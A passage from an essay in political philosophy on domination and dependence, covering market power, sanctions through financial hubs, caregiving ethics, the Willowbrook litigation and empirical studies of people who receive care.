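In the passages Llaguno discusses, Gourevitch agrees that an economic structure is not an agent, but says that there are agents behind it who intend to preserve a system of property that leaves most people without productive assets. These agents need not intend to subjugate anyone in particular. Llaguno also discusses William Clare Roberts, another political theorist, who thinks that the market has arbitrary power over "capitalists and laborers alike". But Roberts insists that people are dominating other people behind the market's power, and complains that those who write about domination by abstractions have never explained how it works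 or why anyone should care.

Others think it is a mistake to look for a culprit. Llaguno cites Nicholas Vrousalis, who argues that capitalism gives owners power as a group even though they share no intention and do not act together. She also cites Søren Mau, who sees the power of capital as an emergent property, one that a system has because of how its parts fit together. Similarly, drivers who are each trying to get home can create a traffic jam that none of them wants and that delays them all.

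Llaguno takes this side. She accepts that people carry out every purchase and every dismissal, but denies that the result can be traced back to them. She calls the problem alienated dependence, in which people create the economy by working and trading, then experience it as a fate they cannot influence. She thinks Margaret Thatcher's remark that nobody can "buck the market" is partly true, because the market does constrain everyone, but partly false, because people made it and could change it. She objects that strangers who depend on one another through things such as money and machines have no say in how they do so, but she does not object to the dependence itself.

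The cooperatives that the Knights wanted show how these views differ. In 1887 an organiser in Louisiana hoped to lease a plantation that the workers would run themselves. Suppose they had done so, and the price of sugar then fell by a fifth. The owner of the plantation next door cuts wages, and the cooperative's members vote to cut their own pay. Gourevitch's complaint applies only to the plantation next door, because the cooperative has no owner, but Llaguno's applies to both. She draws on the historian Ellen Meiksins Wood, who held that workers' cooperatives have to obey the market much as capitalists do.

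The members of the cooperative are worse off, so dependence can harm people who have no master. But unlike the neighbours, they have nobody to flatter, and they can argue openly about how to share the loss without fear of dismissal. If the price fell because of a good harvest in Cuba, the fall resembles a drought, but if the government removed a tariff or a few refiners agreed to pay less, the members could demand reasons for that decision. Most market prices result from both kinds of cause. Nobody sets them, but legislatures and courts set the rules that shape them and decide what happens to people who can't afford to pay.

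Roberts's question of why anyone should care about domination by abstractions therefore has two answers. A recession can cost people their homes even though nobody intended it, which is bad whether or not we call it domination. It also gives particular employers more power over particular workers, such as the employee who would lose £19,500, and this is domination in the ordinary republican sense. Gourevitch and Roberts are right to look for people behind the market, if only because people can be asked to change it, but Llaguno is also right that the search may not find anyone who is to blame.

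Her remedy is to bring production under democratic control, though she leaves open what that would look like. Marx warned in the *Grundrisse* that if money loses its social power, "you must give it to persons to exercise over persons". He hoped that people would eventually exercise it together. Roberts, in a phrase Llaguno quotes, describes Marx's goal as "a republic without independence", in which people would rely on one another without masters. But a committee that allocates flour would have a power over the baker that no single customer had, and he would be safer only if he and his neighbours could remove its members.

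### When each side needs the other

People who defend economic dependence often say that it runs both ways, and that planters, for example, needed cane cutters as much as cane cutters needed wages. Llaguno shares Cockburn's worry that "interdependence" is too vague a word for such relationships. It can hide a difference that Smith described when he wrote that in the long run a workman may be as necessary to his master as his master is to him, but that the master's need is less immediate. Many masters could live for a year or two on what they had saved, while many workmen could not last a week.

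The Louisiana sugar workers found a moment when the planters' need was more urgent. Once the cane ripened, someone had to cut it before frost ruined it. Gourevitch tells how the Knights demanded higher wages, and payment in money instead of tickets, and called a strike for 1 November 1887. One absent cutter would have cost the planters almost nothing, but thousands struck. The planters had threatened to replace them with convicts. The state sent militia with Gatling guns, who broke the strike and drove many strikers into Thibodaux, where a judge declared martial law. The militia then withdrew, leaving the town to white vigilantes whom the same judge had organised. Over three days, the vigilantes killed unarmed workers and their relatives. Nobody ever made a credible count of the dead.

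As in the theory of mutual dependence, the planters needed the workers, and this gave the workers real bargaining power for a few weeks. But being needed protects people only while the other side cannot replace them or force them to work. The planters could try to do both because the courts and the militia were on their side, whereas Smith's tradesman could assume that his customers would not use armed force against him.

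Mutual need may not remove domination even where power is equal. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt, who imagined the two equally fast gunslingers, applied this point to gun ownership in *Domination without Inequality?* (2018). Giving everyone a gun might equalise their power to kill, but it would leave each person at the mercy of all the others. A law that disarmed everyone would do more for their freedom.

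Businesses can be in a similar position. Suppose a brewery buys all its bottles from one glassworks, which has no other customer. If either stopped trading, both would be bankrupt within two months, before the survivor could find a substitute. The threat of ruin probably keeps each from doing its worst to the other, which might suggest that neither dominates, but it does little to prevent smaller abuses. The glassworks can deliver a week late, and the brewery can pay a month late, because each knows that the other will not destroy itself over a delay. The threat also fails as a check if one of the owners is reckless, or sells to somebody who would be glad to see both firms close.

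A contract that a court will enforce works better, because the brewery can then claim damages for a late delivery without ruining either business. A second glassworks would also help the brewery, though it would leave the first glassworks more vulnerable. Schmidt's case therefore shows that people who rely on each other may have equal power without having control over that power, though it doesn't show that mutual dependence is useless as a protection.

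### Hubs

Smith's argument about tradesmen led some later writers to hope that a country with many trading partners would likewise not have to obey any one of them. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman challenged this hope in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), arguing that connections in the networks that the world economy runs on are unevenly spread. Each bank that joins a widely used payment system makes it more useful to the next bank, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut someone out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

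One of their examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company that runs a messaging system through which banks around the world arrange payments. In 2012, under pressure from the United States and the European Union, SWIFT cut off Iranian banks. The Iranian banks had dealt with many foreign banks, which could have replaced one another, but had reached nearly all of them through SWIFT.

In August 2025 the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court in The Hague, for his part in authorising arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. In November Guillou told Le Monde that American companies, including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal, had closed his accounts. Expedia, another American company, cancelled his booking at a hotel in France a few hours after he made it. He said that much of the world's banking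 system had in effect blacklisted him.

Guillou had the protections that should make distant providers safe. Europe has thousands of hotels, and he could ordinarily switch from one to another easily. The hotel in France was presumably willing to have him as a guest. But the companies that connected him to hotels and shops were subject to American law, and European banks that do business in dollars cannot easily ignore that law. These banks need access to the American financial system far more than they need one judge as a customer. The hotel, the booking company and the banks all relied on one another, and the American government could use that reliance against him without owning any of them.

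The case also shows that a hub can remove the protection of anonymity. A farmer can't refuse to feed a judge whose rulings he dislikes, because he doesn't know which potatoes the judge will eat, but a payment network has to know who is paying. The sanctions could therefore single out Guillou without affecting other customers' bookings, so few of them had any reason to complain on his behalf. The American government isn't accountable to him either. He can ask the US Treasury to take him off the list, but he would be appealing to the government that put him on it, and he can't vote in American elections.

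People who fear a hub can try to build another. Guillou called on European authorities to use a law that forbids companies in the EU to comply with certain foreign sanctions, and some European politicians want a European card network to compete with the American ones. Each time a government uses a hub as a weapon, it gives others a stronger reason to build an alternative. But shops and customers are each reluctant to adopt a new card until many of the other group have, so a second network may take many years to become a real alternative.

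Where a second hub is impractical, the law can make the existing one answerable. Many countries have long required railways and telephone companies to serve anyone who pays the standard charge, whatever the company thinks of them. A similar rule for card networks would protect the baker from a company that disliked his politics, even if he had no other way to take payments. The rule would not have protected Guillou, because the companies that dropped him were obeying their government.

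## Caregiving as a test: can unequal power be harmless?

If a law requires the only bread-seller in town to serve everyone, his customers have little to fear from him. Gheaus, in *Republican Families?*, uses this example to show how much less the law can do inside a family. She imagines a couple, Ada and Bob, who separate after years in which Ada looked after the children and Bob earned the money. A court can order Ada to let Bob see the children, but it can't make the children trust him, and Ada has a good deal of influence over whether they do. The court can also order Bob to share his earnings with Ada, but he can still take a job that pays less.

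An infant gets almost everything from one or two people and can neither leave nor dismiss them. Some adults with profound disabilities depend on their carers in the same way all their lives. If such a relationship can be good, depending deeply on someone much more powerful is not enough to harm a person. The republican view seems to imply that these relationships always involve domination. Good parents would then wrong their children in roughly the way a kind master wrongs his slave, which is very hard to believe.

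### Unequal power and domination

Kittay thinks relationships of unequal power can be good. According to Walsh's *Caregiving and the Abuse of Power* (2019), Kittay calls unequal power "endemic to dependency relations" in *Love's Labor* but adds that it does not always amount to domination. She reserves that word for illegitimate uses of power, which go against the interests of the person subject to it. A mother who holds her struggling toddler still to brush his teeth is using her greater power over him, but she isn't dominating him. The person who needs care can also mistreat the carer. A rich old man may threaten to sack his nurse unless she works through the night, and a mother may make the daughter who cares for her feel guilty for ever going out.

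Pettit asks whether anything would stop a person from misusing power, whereas Kittay asks how the person uses it. By her test, good parents don't dominate their children, but it seems that a kind master doesn't dominate his slave either, for as long as he stays kind. Kittay could reply that nobody can legitimately own another person, however well he treats him. But then merely holding power is sometimes domination, and we need to know which kinds of power people may legitimately hold. Sociological critics have complained that her use of "power", "dependency" and "care" is confusing, which matters here. They compare her account with that of Steven Lukes, who argued that powerful people can also shape what others want. A nursing-home resident who has learned to ask for nothing may seem content, and it is unclear whether Kittay would say that the staff dominate her.

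Palynchuk (2022), in *The Dependency Challenge to (Dispositional) Theories of Domination*, argues that theories which equate domination with the mere ability to interfere give a poor account of people with severe cognitive disabilities. He thinks domination requires actual interference. If the ability were enough, such a person's best carer and her worst might both dominate her. But relatives choosing a home for her would want to know who would find out if a resident were hit, even if nobody had hit one so far. Palynchuk and Pettit could agree that the home needs this oversight, though Palynchuk could call it a precaution against domination and Pettit would say that residents without it are already dominated.

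### How much force good care needs

Walsh argues that a carer who never used her power, hoping to avoid the problem, would be a bad carer. Two-year-olds refuse medicine, toothbrushes and car seats, and when persuasion and games fail, somebody has to strap them into the seat. He also cites Carol Weinstein's research on student teachers. Those who thought of caring purely as warmth found it hard to enforce rules, and a classroom without rules can become too chaotic for teaching or caring.

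It is much harder to say how much force is too much. Walsh considers several limits and rejects them all. A carer could use the least force that works, but cutting an old man's fingernails may require pinning him to a chair, and trimmed nails don't justify that. She could set a low limit and never exceed it, but then she could not put a furious child in a car seat. If she stopped whenever the person became distressed, few toddlers would get their vaccinations.

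This leaves a grey area in which carers can use too much power without noticing. Walsh takes one example from Karen Pyke's research on ageing parents and their children. A woman named Florence pressed her husband to hire a helper for his 91-year-old mother, who lived alone and didn't want one. They decided the mother would have the helper "whether she likes it or not". Walsh says we know too little to judge whether this was good care, and Florence may not have been able to judge it either.

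This can happen even when power corrupts no one. Walsh thinks that carers who want the best for someone can go wrong by attending only to the result. He advises them to consider the person's dignity, her autonomy and their relationship with her as well as her quality of life. A nurse in another study admitted that staff sometimes held patients by force to take specimens because they wanted the patients to get well, but "you forget to treat them with dignity". Walsh thinks the staff could have kept the patients' dignity in mind even if the force was unavoidable. His advice should help a conscientious nurse, but it can't help one who is sure she already follows it, and in a grey area she is a poor judge of her own conduct.

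Carers also have to act without knowing exactly what the person needs. Clifford's *When Care and Violence Converge* (2013) quotes Kittay on her daughter Sesha's illnesses: "we don't know what bothers her, what hurts her". Kittay relies on paid workers and disability activists to help interpret Sesha's needs. A second carer is therefore useful even in a loving home where nobody suspects abuse, because she may notice a toothache the first missed.

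In *The Indirect Approach*, Carter (2021) defends changing the surroundings of people with dementia as a gentler way of interfering with them, though we would find this infantilising in other cases. A daughter might keep her father's car keys out of sight, for example, so that they don't argue about driving every morning. This spares him distress, but he can't object to something he hasn't noticed, so it is all the more important that somebody besides his daughter agrees he shouldn't drive.

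### Must republicans condemn good parents?

Neither Pettit's demand for shared control nor Lovett's for known rules fits children well, since a toddler should not control his own bedtime and babies can't know any rules. Gheaus therefore returns to Pettit's earlier idea that power is arbitrary if its holder can use it without regard to the interests of the person subject to it. By this definition, parents don't dominate a child by making her go to school, but they do if they could refuse her helpful medical treatment, or permanently separate her from a nanny who has looked after her for years, without having to show that this was good for her.

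The law could take away some of these powers, but Gheaus doubts that it could end domination. Nobody could review everything parents do, and much of the harm they can cause is psychological and hard to detect. More importantly, children need an intimate relationship with the people who raise them. She thinks intimacy can't survive constant monitoring, including the self-monitoring of a parent who expects to have to justify every word. She also suggests that intimacy involves being open to hurt. If a father's coldness could not hurt his son, they would not be close. Raising children without any domination would then deprive them of something they need more, so she concludes that republicans should try to minimise domination rather than eliminate it. She thinks the same may be true of friends and lovers, though unlike children, they can leave.

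Her argument about monitoring is convincing against constant surveillance, but parents don't seem to become less loving because a nurse weighs the baby once a month or a teacher sees the child every weekday. Her argument about being open to hurt shows less than she suggests, because Pettit is mainly concerned with basic liberties. A father who can hurt his son by sulking does not thereby control where the son lives or whom he meets. Still, there will be hours at home when a parent could do serious harm and nobody would know, and no tolerable arrangement could remove them all.

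This remaining power is not obviously bad for a child whose parents never abuse it. A newborn, like the tenant who doesn't know that she has no lease, doesn't try to placate anyone, but an older child may. A nine-year-old girl who has learned which subjects make her father angry may avoid them even if he has never punished her. The reason to check parents' power over infants is therefore the risk of abuse. With older children, another reason is what they do to avoid trouble.

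Gheaus's main remedy is to break up parents' monopoly of care. Children would be free to keep up relationships with other adults, with or without their parents' approval, as long as the relationships did them no harm. Each child might also have a secular godparent, with duties towards the child and a right to spend time with them. These adults would have to be both numerous and independent of the parents. Suppose that a grandmother, a neighbour and a teacher each have a 40 per cent chance of noticing that a father is hurting his son. If each notices independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent. But if the father can stop the grandmother's visits, avoid the neighbour and change his son's school, the chance may fall to almost nothing. Gheaus admits that somebody would still have to work out how to decide which adults are good for a child, and where to find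 enough godparents.

### Patients and clinicians

*Civic Republican Medical Ethics* applies republican ideas to hospitals and home care. It quotes a report on services for people with intellectual disabilities and challenging behaviour, in which "support staff had control over every aspect of the lives of participants" and casually refused their requests.

Publishing the rules would remove some of this power. If a ward has a written policy on visitors, patients know what is allowed and have less reason to flatter the manager than if she decides case by case. Other proposals would give patients some control. Mental health tribunals could review the power to interfere with a patient as well as each use of it, and patients could question staff at regular public meetings. Some people with mental illness carry crisis cards, which could also record when their doctors have agreed to intervene and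 when they have agreed not to.

The article also considers people who, like the businessman who helped with the widow's rent, can stop helping whenever they like. A therapist can decline to offer more sessions, and a brother can stop driving his sister to her appointments. The article calls this "assistive arbitrary power" and leaves open whether it is domination, but still proposes remedies. A hospital can explain how it allots therapy and let patients appeal. Nobody would want the brother to account for every lift, but if his sister could count on a patient transport service, she would be less beholden to him even if she never used it.

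The philosopher Marilyn Friedman objects that republicans underrate dependence. She points out that anyone who can help a person climb the stairs can also throw her down them, so we can't remove the power to harm without losing the power to help. The article replies that republicans can treat freedom from unchecked power as a major advantage without sacrificing any health to secure it. This is close to Gheaus's conclusion and seems right. But a patient can use most of these remedies only if she can speak at a meeting or make an agreement while she is well, and some people can never do either.

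### Willowbrook

Willowbrook State School, on Staten Island in New York, housed people with intellectual disabilities. The state intended it for 4,000 people but kept over 6,200 there in 1969, when it was the largest state-run institution of its kind, according to *Forty Years After The Willowbrook Consent Decree* (2015) by the National Council on Disability, a federal agency.

Judge Orrin Judd, who visited Willowbrook, described it in *New York St. Ass'n for Retard. Child., Inc. v. Rockefeller* (1973). More than three-quarters of the residents had severe or profound disabilities, and over half had lived there for more than twenty years. Parents described injuries including broken teeth, the loss of an eye and an ear that another resident had partly bitten off. Willowbrook had over 1,300 reported injuries, assaults and fights in eight months of 1972, or more than five a day. It had half the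 doctors it needed, and one attendant often watched 15 or more residents, even those with the most severe disabilities. A 1964 professional standard called for one attendant for every five such residents on the first shift.

Most residents lived behind locked gates and had little chance of complaining effectively. But other people had known about the conditions for years. Legislative reports had included complaints of overcrowding and understaffing since 1964, yet the population did not peak until 1969. Between December 1970 and November 1971, a hiring freeze stopped the school from replacing staff who left. Senator Robert Kennedy called the school a "snake pit". According to the American Civil Liberties Union, public outrage grew after the journalist Geraldo Rivera broadcast film of disabled children lying naked on the floor, many of them in their own faeces.

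In 1972, parents, volunteer organisations and some of the residents sued the state. Such lawsuits were almost unknown. The ACLU's *Cleaning Up the Snake Pit* explains that parents or guardians had usually requested or agreed to the admissions. The admissions therefore counted as voluntary, and many people thought this left no legal basis for complaints about conditions. Judge Judd found that even the voluntary residents had nowhere else to go. He ruled that the constitution did not entitle residents to treatment, but did entitle them to protection from harm and to living conditions at least as good as a prisoner's. He banned seclusion and ordered the state to hire at least 85 more nurses and 15 more doctors.

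The state did not fully comply, but Judd declined to hold officials in contempt because he could not determine which of them was to blame. After a change of government in New York, the two sides settled through a consent decree. It set standards in 23 areas and required the state to reduce Willowbrook to 250 beds within six years and to develop homes in the community. When he approved it in *New York State Ass'n for Retard. Ch., Inc. v. Carey* (1975), Judd said that harm could come from neglect and also from conditions that made residents lose abilities or kept them from developing any.

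Even then, the courts had to press the state to comply. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Nysarc & Parisi v. Carey* records that in 1982 Judge John Bartels found that the state had violated the decree and ordered that a special master be appointed to monitor compliance. An appeals court upheld that order but overturned Bartels's refusal to modify the decree. In 1983 the state announced plans to close Willowbrook, and it closed the institution in 1987. A permanent injunction signed in 1993 still protects its former residents. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) says that monitoring will continue until the last of them dies.

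### Complaining on someone else's behalf

Parents were part of both the problem at Willowbrook and the remedy. Judd warned that the interests of a parent who wants to give up caring for a disabled child may conflict with the child's, so a parent's application should not automatically count as the child's consent. But parents also brought the lawsuit, and ten of them testified. Before that, a mother unhappy with the staff could complain, but her child would probably have to stay in their care afterwards. Guardians are in a much stronger position if they can move the person somewhere else.

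The consent decree set up a Consumer Advisory Board to act as a parent for residents who had no parent or guardian active in their lives. Oakes (1979), in *New York State Association for Retarded Children, Inc. v. Carey*, put their number at 699. The board aimed to visit each of them once every three months, but its three staff could each visit only about 20 people a month, or 180 in total over that time. It therefore asked the state to fund five posts, two of them for people already working for it as consultants. The five posts would cost about $130,000 a year, or a third of 1 per cent of Willowbrook's budget. The state fought the request as far as a federal appeals court, and lost. A provider that controls a representative's budget can leave her no time to visit the people she represents, and she can't do much for them without visiting.

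The decree also created a Review Panel of seven people to check whether the state was keeping its promises. The plaintiffs chose three members, the state chose two, and the other two were experts acceptable to both sides. The panel could enter any building and see any record. Its recommendations bound the state unless officials objected within 15 days, in which case the officials had to show a court what was wrong with the recommendations. Legislative reports in the 1960s had described many of the same problems, but nobody was required to solve them. The court could force the state to act, but only once somebody had sued.

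Representatives can also disagree with one another. In 2000, lawyers for the former residents went to court to stop a father from moving his son from the son's home in New York to Puerto Rico. The judge considered appointing a separate guardian for the son, and the dispute led to an agreement on visits. Whether the father knew his son best or the lawyers had good reason to worry about the move, the son at least had more than one person thinking about what was good for him, and a judge who could hear them both.

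At Willowbrook, the state provided the care, and for years the people best placed to correct its failures also worked for the state. This supports Kittay's recent doubts about making the state the ultimate source of doulia. She told Careful Thinking that insisting on support is in tension with making sure that those who give it don't dominate, and that the difficulty is "how to keep power in the right places and out of the wrong places". She would keep the state "pretty far away from the actual dependency relationships themselves". This surprised the interviewer, because the legal scholar Erika Bachiochi had criticised Kittay for turning to the state too quickly.

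Keeping the state away is also dangerous, because there may then be nobody to inspect the home. It might be better for the state to pay for care without being the only provider or the only inspector. The Willowbrook decree went some way towards this by making the state pay for a panel on which its own nominees were a minority. A federal court's power to overrule state officials also mattered. Gheaus quotes a similar view from the philosopher Véronique Munoz-Dardé, that children are safest from domination when the family and the state each restrict the other's power.

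### What a large institution cannot copy

Most parents don't need a review panel, partly because they love their children and see them every day. They notice when a child stops eating, and they worry. Attendants can grow fond of residents too, but Willowbrook made this difficult. An attendant with 15 residents on an eight-hour shift has 32 minutes for each, including feeding and washing. With five residents she would have 96. Almost 40 per cent of the attendants left each year. If all were equally likely to leave, only about 8 per cent (0.6⁵) of those who knew a boy at ten would still be there when he was fifteen. In practice, new staff probably leave soonest, so a few attendants would know him well and he would meet many strangers.

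Oakes attached to his ruling, as a typical case, a review of a blind fifteen-year-old boy at another state institution. Eleven members of staff attended the meeting. The boy had been there since he was three, and his mother neither visited nor wrote. The recreation therapist had stopped seeing him individually, and his teacher wanted him to go to school in another building as soon as there was a place. The meeting recommended continuing his present medication and programmes. The notes are not callous, and mention that he enjoyed attention and liked throwing balls and playing with noisy toys. But nobody at the meeting was there because they loved him, and regulation could not have changed that.

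A large institution can still copy other things that protect children at home and don't require affection. It can allow unannounced visits and give each resident an outside representative and the chance to move elsewhere. Gheaus accepts that parents should have some unchecked power because children would lose intimacy if outsiders watched everything their parents did. That argument doesn't apply to an institution with one attendant to 15 residents, because there is little intimacy for inspections to disrupt. Residents do still need privacy when somebody washes them.

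## What studies of people who receive help show

In December 1998, Arkansas began letting some people who needed help with washing and dressing hire their own helpers, a choice the residents of Willowbrook did not have. New Jersey and Florida followed, and all three states tested the scheme, called Cash and Counseling, in randomised trials. *Effect of Consumer Direction on Adults' Personal Care and Well-Being* (2005), which the research firm Mathematica prepared for the US Department of Health and Human Services, reports the results for adults. The trials are probably the closest anyone has come to changing how much control people have over their help without changing their need for it.

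### Hiring your own helper

The participants were 5,581 adults on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for Americans with low incomes. All had volunteered, and a lottery decided which kind of help they got. The control group used home-care agencies, which picked the workers and set their hours. The treatment group could take a monthly allowance, typically $313 in Arkansas and $1,097 in New Jersey, and spend it on workers of their choice or on things such as ramps and washing machines. Participants who could not manage the money could name a friend or relative to do it. Counsellors advised on hiring and dismissing workers, reviewed spending plans and checked that nobody was exploiting the participant.

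Nine months later, the researchers interviewed 4,751 of the participants or people who spoke for them. In each pair below, the first figure is for people offered the allowance and the second is for the agency group. Differences of fewer than five points could easily be due to chance.

| Group | Unmet need for help with daily living, such as washing or eating | Neglected by a paid carer | Very satisfied with life |
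|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, under 65 | 26% / 41% | 14% / 34% | 43% / 23% |
| New Jersey, under 65 | 46% / 55% | 21% / 34% | 38% / 21% |
| Florida, under 60 | 27% / 34% | 19% / 23% | 64% / 50% |
| Arkansas, 65 and over | 36% / 37% | 11% / 26% | 56% / 37% |
| New Jersey, 65 and over | 44% / 58% | 16% / 23% | 47% / 25% |
| Florida, 60 and over | 43% / 47% | 24% / 23% | 36% / 28% |

Critics had feared that untrained workers would cause accidents or overlook illness. The researchers compared 11 measures of health, including falls and bedsores, in each of the six groups. Chance alone would make about three of those 66 comparisons statistically significant, some in each direction. Twelve were, and all 12 favoured the people offered the allowance.

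These averages understate the allowance's effect on those who received it, because many people in the treatment group never received it. Among older people in Florida who still lived at home, only 39 per cent were getting the allowance after nine months. If the offer made no difference to the rest, the 8-point gain in life satisfaction across the group implies a gain of about 20 points (8 ÷ 0.39) among those getting the allowance. The same calculation gives about 26 points for older people in Arkansas.

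The two groups also differed in how much care they got. In Arkansas, where workers were scarce, *The Effects of Cash and Counseling on Personal Care Services* found that many people in the control group had no paid help, and that those who had some received only two-thirds of what they were entitled to. This shortfall explains part of the control group's greater unmet need, but not all of it. New Jersey had found that its agencies typically delivered the full amount, and the allowance still reduced unmet need there. In Arkansas, younger people offered the allowance got fewer total hours of paid and unpaid help than those in the control group (97 against 120 over two weeks), but still reported less unmet need, perhaps because more of them had help in the evenings and at weekends.

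Most people hired someone they already knew. Among older people in Arkansas who received an allowance, 79 per cent hired a relative, usually a son or daughter. They may have been happier because they were in charge, because a daughter was kinder than a stranger, or because she was now paid for work she already did. Paying her is close to what Kittay's principle of doulia requires. Hiring her also made the dependence more personal, and most people would find it harder to dismiss a daughter than to complain to an agency.

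The answers may be biased. People who lost the lottery may have complained about their agency out of disappointment. In about six out of ten interviews, a proxy answered for the participant. The researchers did not ask proxies about unmet needs or satisfaction if they were also the participant's paid carers, which was much more common in the treatment group. In Arkansas, people who answered for themselves reported less unmet need with the allowance, but there was no significant difference when a proxy answered. The evidence is therefore weakest for people who cannot speak for themselves, like Kittay's daughter Sesha.

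Results elsewhere are less striking. *The Effects and Costs of Personalized Budgets for People with Disabilities*, a systematic review, describes an evaluation in which people with learning disabilities rated their health worse with a budget than without one, and people with physical disabilities rated it the same. Neither result was statistically significant. The review also describes a comparison in which people who directed their own care were more satisfied on four of five measures, but that study did not assign people at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

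Republicans would expect a carer to behave better if the client can dismiss her, and the figures on neglect fit that expectation. But because the two groups' carers did not behave equally well, the trials can't show whether unchecked power harms people whose carers treat them well. The trials support the more modest claim that dependence makes other wrongs possible and that control can prevent some of them.

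Control over hiring and firing also left many problems unsolved, and it can't do much about an allowance that is too small. Between a quarter and a half of the people offered the allowance still needed more help with daily living. *Unmet Needs in Self-Directed HCBS Programs* (Mahoney, Mahoney and colleagues, 2019) drew on 76 case studies of participants and found that the remaining needs included health problems, unsuitable surroundings and rest for carers.

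### Choice and predictability in nursing homes

People who cannot choose their helpers may still be able to choose other things. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, Langer and Rodin (1976) suspected that many nursing-home residents were frail partly because they had no decisions to make. At a home in Connecticut, the administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves. They could choose which night to watch a film, and each had a plant to look after. The administrator told residents on another floor that the staff were responsible for them. These residents also had plants and films, but nurses watered the plants and staff chose the film night.

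After three weeks, nurses judged that 93 per cent of first-floor residents had improved, compared with 21 per cent on the second floor. Eighteen months later, 7 of the 47 residents on the first floor and 13 of the 44 on the second had died. Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) presents this as evidence that control lengthened the residents' lives.

The evidence is weaker than that, because if control made no difference to survival, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 9 per cent of the time. Rodin and Langer had to publish a correction because they had overstated its significance. World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* also records that they picked two floors with similar residents and randomly assigned the messages by floor rather than by person. If the floor encouraged to take control happened to have a better nurse, her work would look like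 an effect of choice. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* describes a later test of similar messages, in which the residents encouraged to take control reported more self-esteem and felt more competent. It had only 14 people in each group, too few to show anything about survival.

Despite its faults, this experiment comes closer than Cash and Counseling to comparing two providers who are both kind. Residents on both floors needed much the same help, and nobody suggests that staff mistreated residents on the second floor. If the result is real, kind care can be bad for people when it leaves them nothing to decide.

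Richard Schulz (1976) tried to separate the effects of control from those of predictability. For two months, students visited people in a retirement home. Ten residents decided when their visitors came and how long they stayed. Another ten had as many visits and knew in advance when to expect them, but had no say in the timing. A third group of ten had unannounced visits, and a fourth group of ten had none. Residents who controlled their visits had better health and spirits than those with unannounced visits or none, but no better than those who only knew when their visitors were coming.

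Schulz's residents seem to have gained a good deal from predictability alone, which fits Lovett's early view that known rules reduce domination even for people who have no say in them. But with ten people in each group, the study could have detected an extra benefit from control only if it was nearly a standard deviation, roughly the difference between a man of average height and one 7 centimetres taller. A smaller benefit could still matter a great deal to the residents.

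When the study ended, the students stopped visiting. Two to three and a half years later, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa found that the residents who had gained most from the visits had declined sharply, while the others had stayed much the same. The students had been kind and had never threatened anyone, so dependence seems to have harmed the residents who declined even though nobody abused any power. The residents' control had also been limited, since they could choose the hour of a visit but not whether the visits would continue. The residents in Connecticut could go on making choices after the researchers had left, which may be why their gains seemed to last.

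### When needing help brings company

Margret Baltes, whose work on "managed dependence" Kittay admires, studied how staff respond to residents. Her observers recorded what residents did while washing, dressing or eating, and what the people around them did next. Residents got company when they needed help, as Kittay notes, but usually got no response when they managed alone. Baltes called these patterns the dependency-support script and the independence-ignore script.

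Baltes contrasted this learned dependency with learned helplessness, an idea from experiments in which Martin Seligman and his colleagues gave dogs electric shocks they could not stop. Many of the dogs later made no attempt to escape shocks they could have avoided. The residents Baltes watched had not given up like this, because fumbling with a button usually brought someone over.

The two problems need different remedies: a helpless resident needs to find that her actions make a difference, while a resident who has learned dependency needs company even when she can dress herself. Baltes and her colleagues later trained staff to encourage residents to look after themselves. The staff gave more encouragement, and the residents did more for themselves. This is better evidence than the original observations, which frailty alone might have explained, since a resident who accepts help is also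 more likely to need it. In that case, training the staff should have made no difference.

Silvers complained that dependent people must appear incompetent to get care, and Baltes shows how this can happen even when nobody intends it. A nursing assistant who has to get eight residents to breakfast will finish sooner if she buttons their clothes herself. An inspector may not object, because every resident is clean and dressed on time. Accountability prevents residents from losing abilities this way only if somebody checks what they can still do for themselves.

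### Help between partners

Healthy adults who rely on a husband or wife are less dependent than nursing-home residents, but it is easier to study how help affects them. Brooke Feeney (2007) found that people whose partners accepted their dependence, for example by responding when they were upset, tended to act more independently. She called this a "dependency paradox". Feeney used questionnaires, observed couples in a laboratory and varied the help that people seemed to get from their partners during a task. She also found that people with more accepting partners were more likely to have achieved goals on their own six months later. That last result is a correlation, and confident people may be easier to support. Still, if accepting someone's dependence always made it worse, we would expect the opposite result.

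Niall Bolger and his colleagues (2000) asked couples to keep daily diaries while one partner prepared for the New York bar examination. The candidates tended to feel worse when they noticed their partners' support, and better when their partners recorded giving support that the candidates hadn't noticed. Since people probably get more support on bad days, the diaries alone can't show that the support lowered their mood. Bolger and David Amarel (2007) therefore ran experiments with students who expected to give a speech. Open advice did little to calm the students and sometimes made them more anxious, apparently because it implied that they couldn't cope. Advice they overheard worked better.

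If a kind partner's help can make someone feel incapable, dependence does some harm that no complaints procedure would remove. The harm may be smaller when both partners help each other. In another diary study of couples, Bolger and colleagues found that people were in a better mood on days when they gave support as well as receiving it. This is one reason to think interdependence is easier to bear than one-way dependence, even if it doesn't remove either partner's power.

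These findings don't transfer easily to people who need a great deal of care. A law student usually copes alone, so an offer of help may alarm her. Someone whom an assistant lifts out of bed every morning knows she is being helped, and she may have stopped seeing the help as a judgement on her abilities. As with the hidden car keys, people also can't refuse or criticise help that is hidden from them.

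Psychologists have also tested whether running one's own life matters only in cultures that prize self-sufficiency. Valery Chirkov and colleagues (2003) asked 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they followed various customs, some of which emphasised relying on one's family and others going one's own way. In all four countries, and for both sorts of custom, people who followed customs because they believed in them reported greater well-being than people who did so under pressure. A Korean daughter who asks her parents' advice because she values it acts autonomously in this sense, though not independently. The study supports distinguishing self-determination from self-sufficiency, but it relied on questionnaires, and people who are happier for other reasons may find it easier to endorse the customs they grew up with.

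### Doctors who rely on a tool

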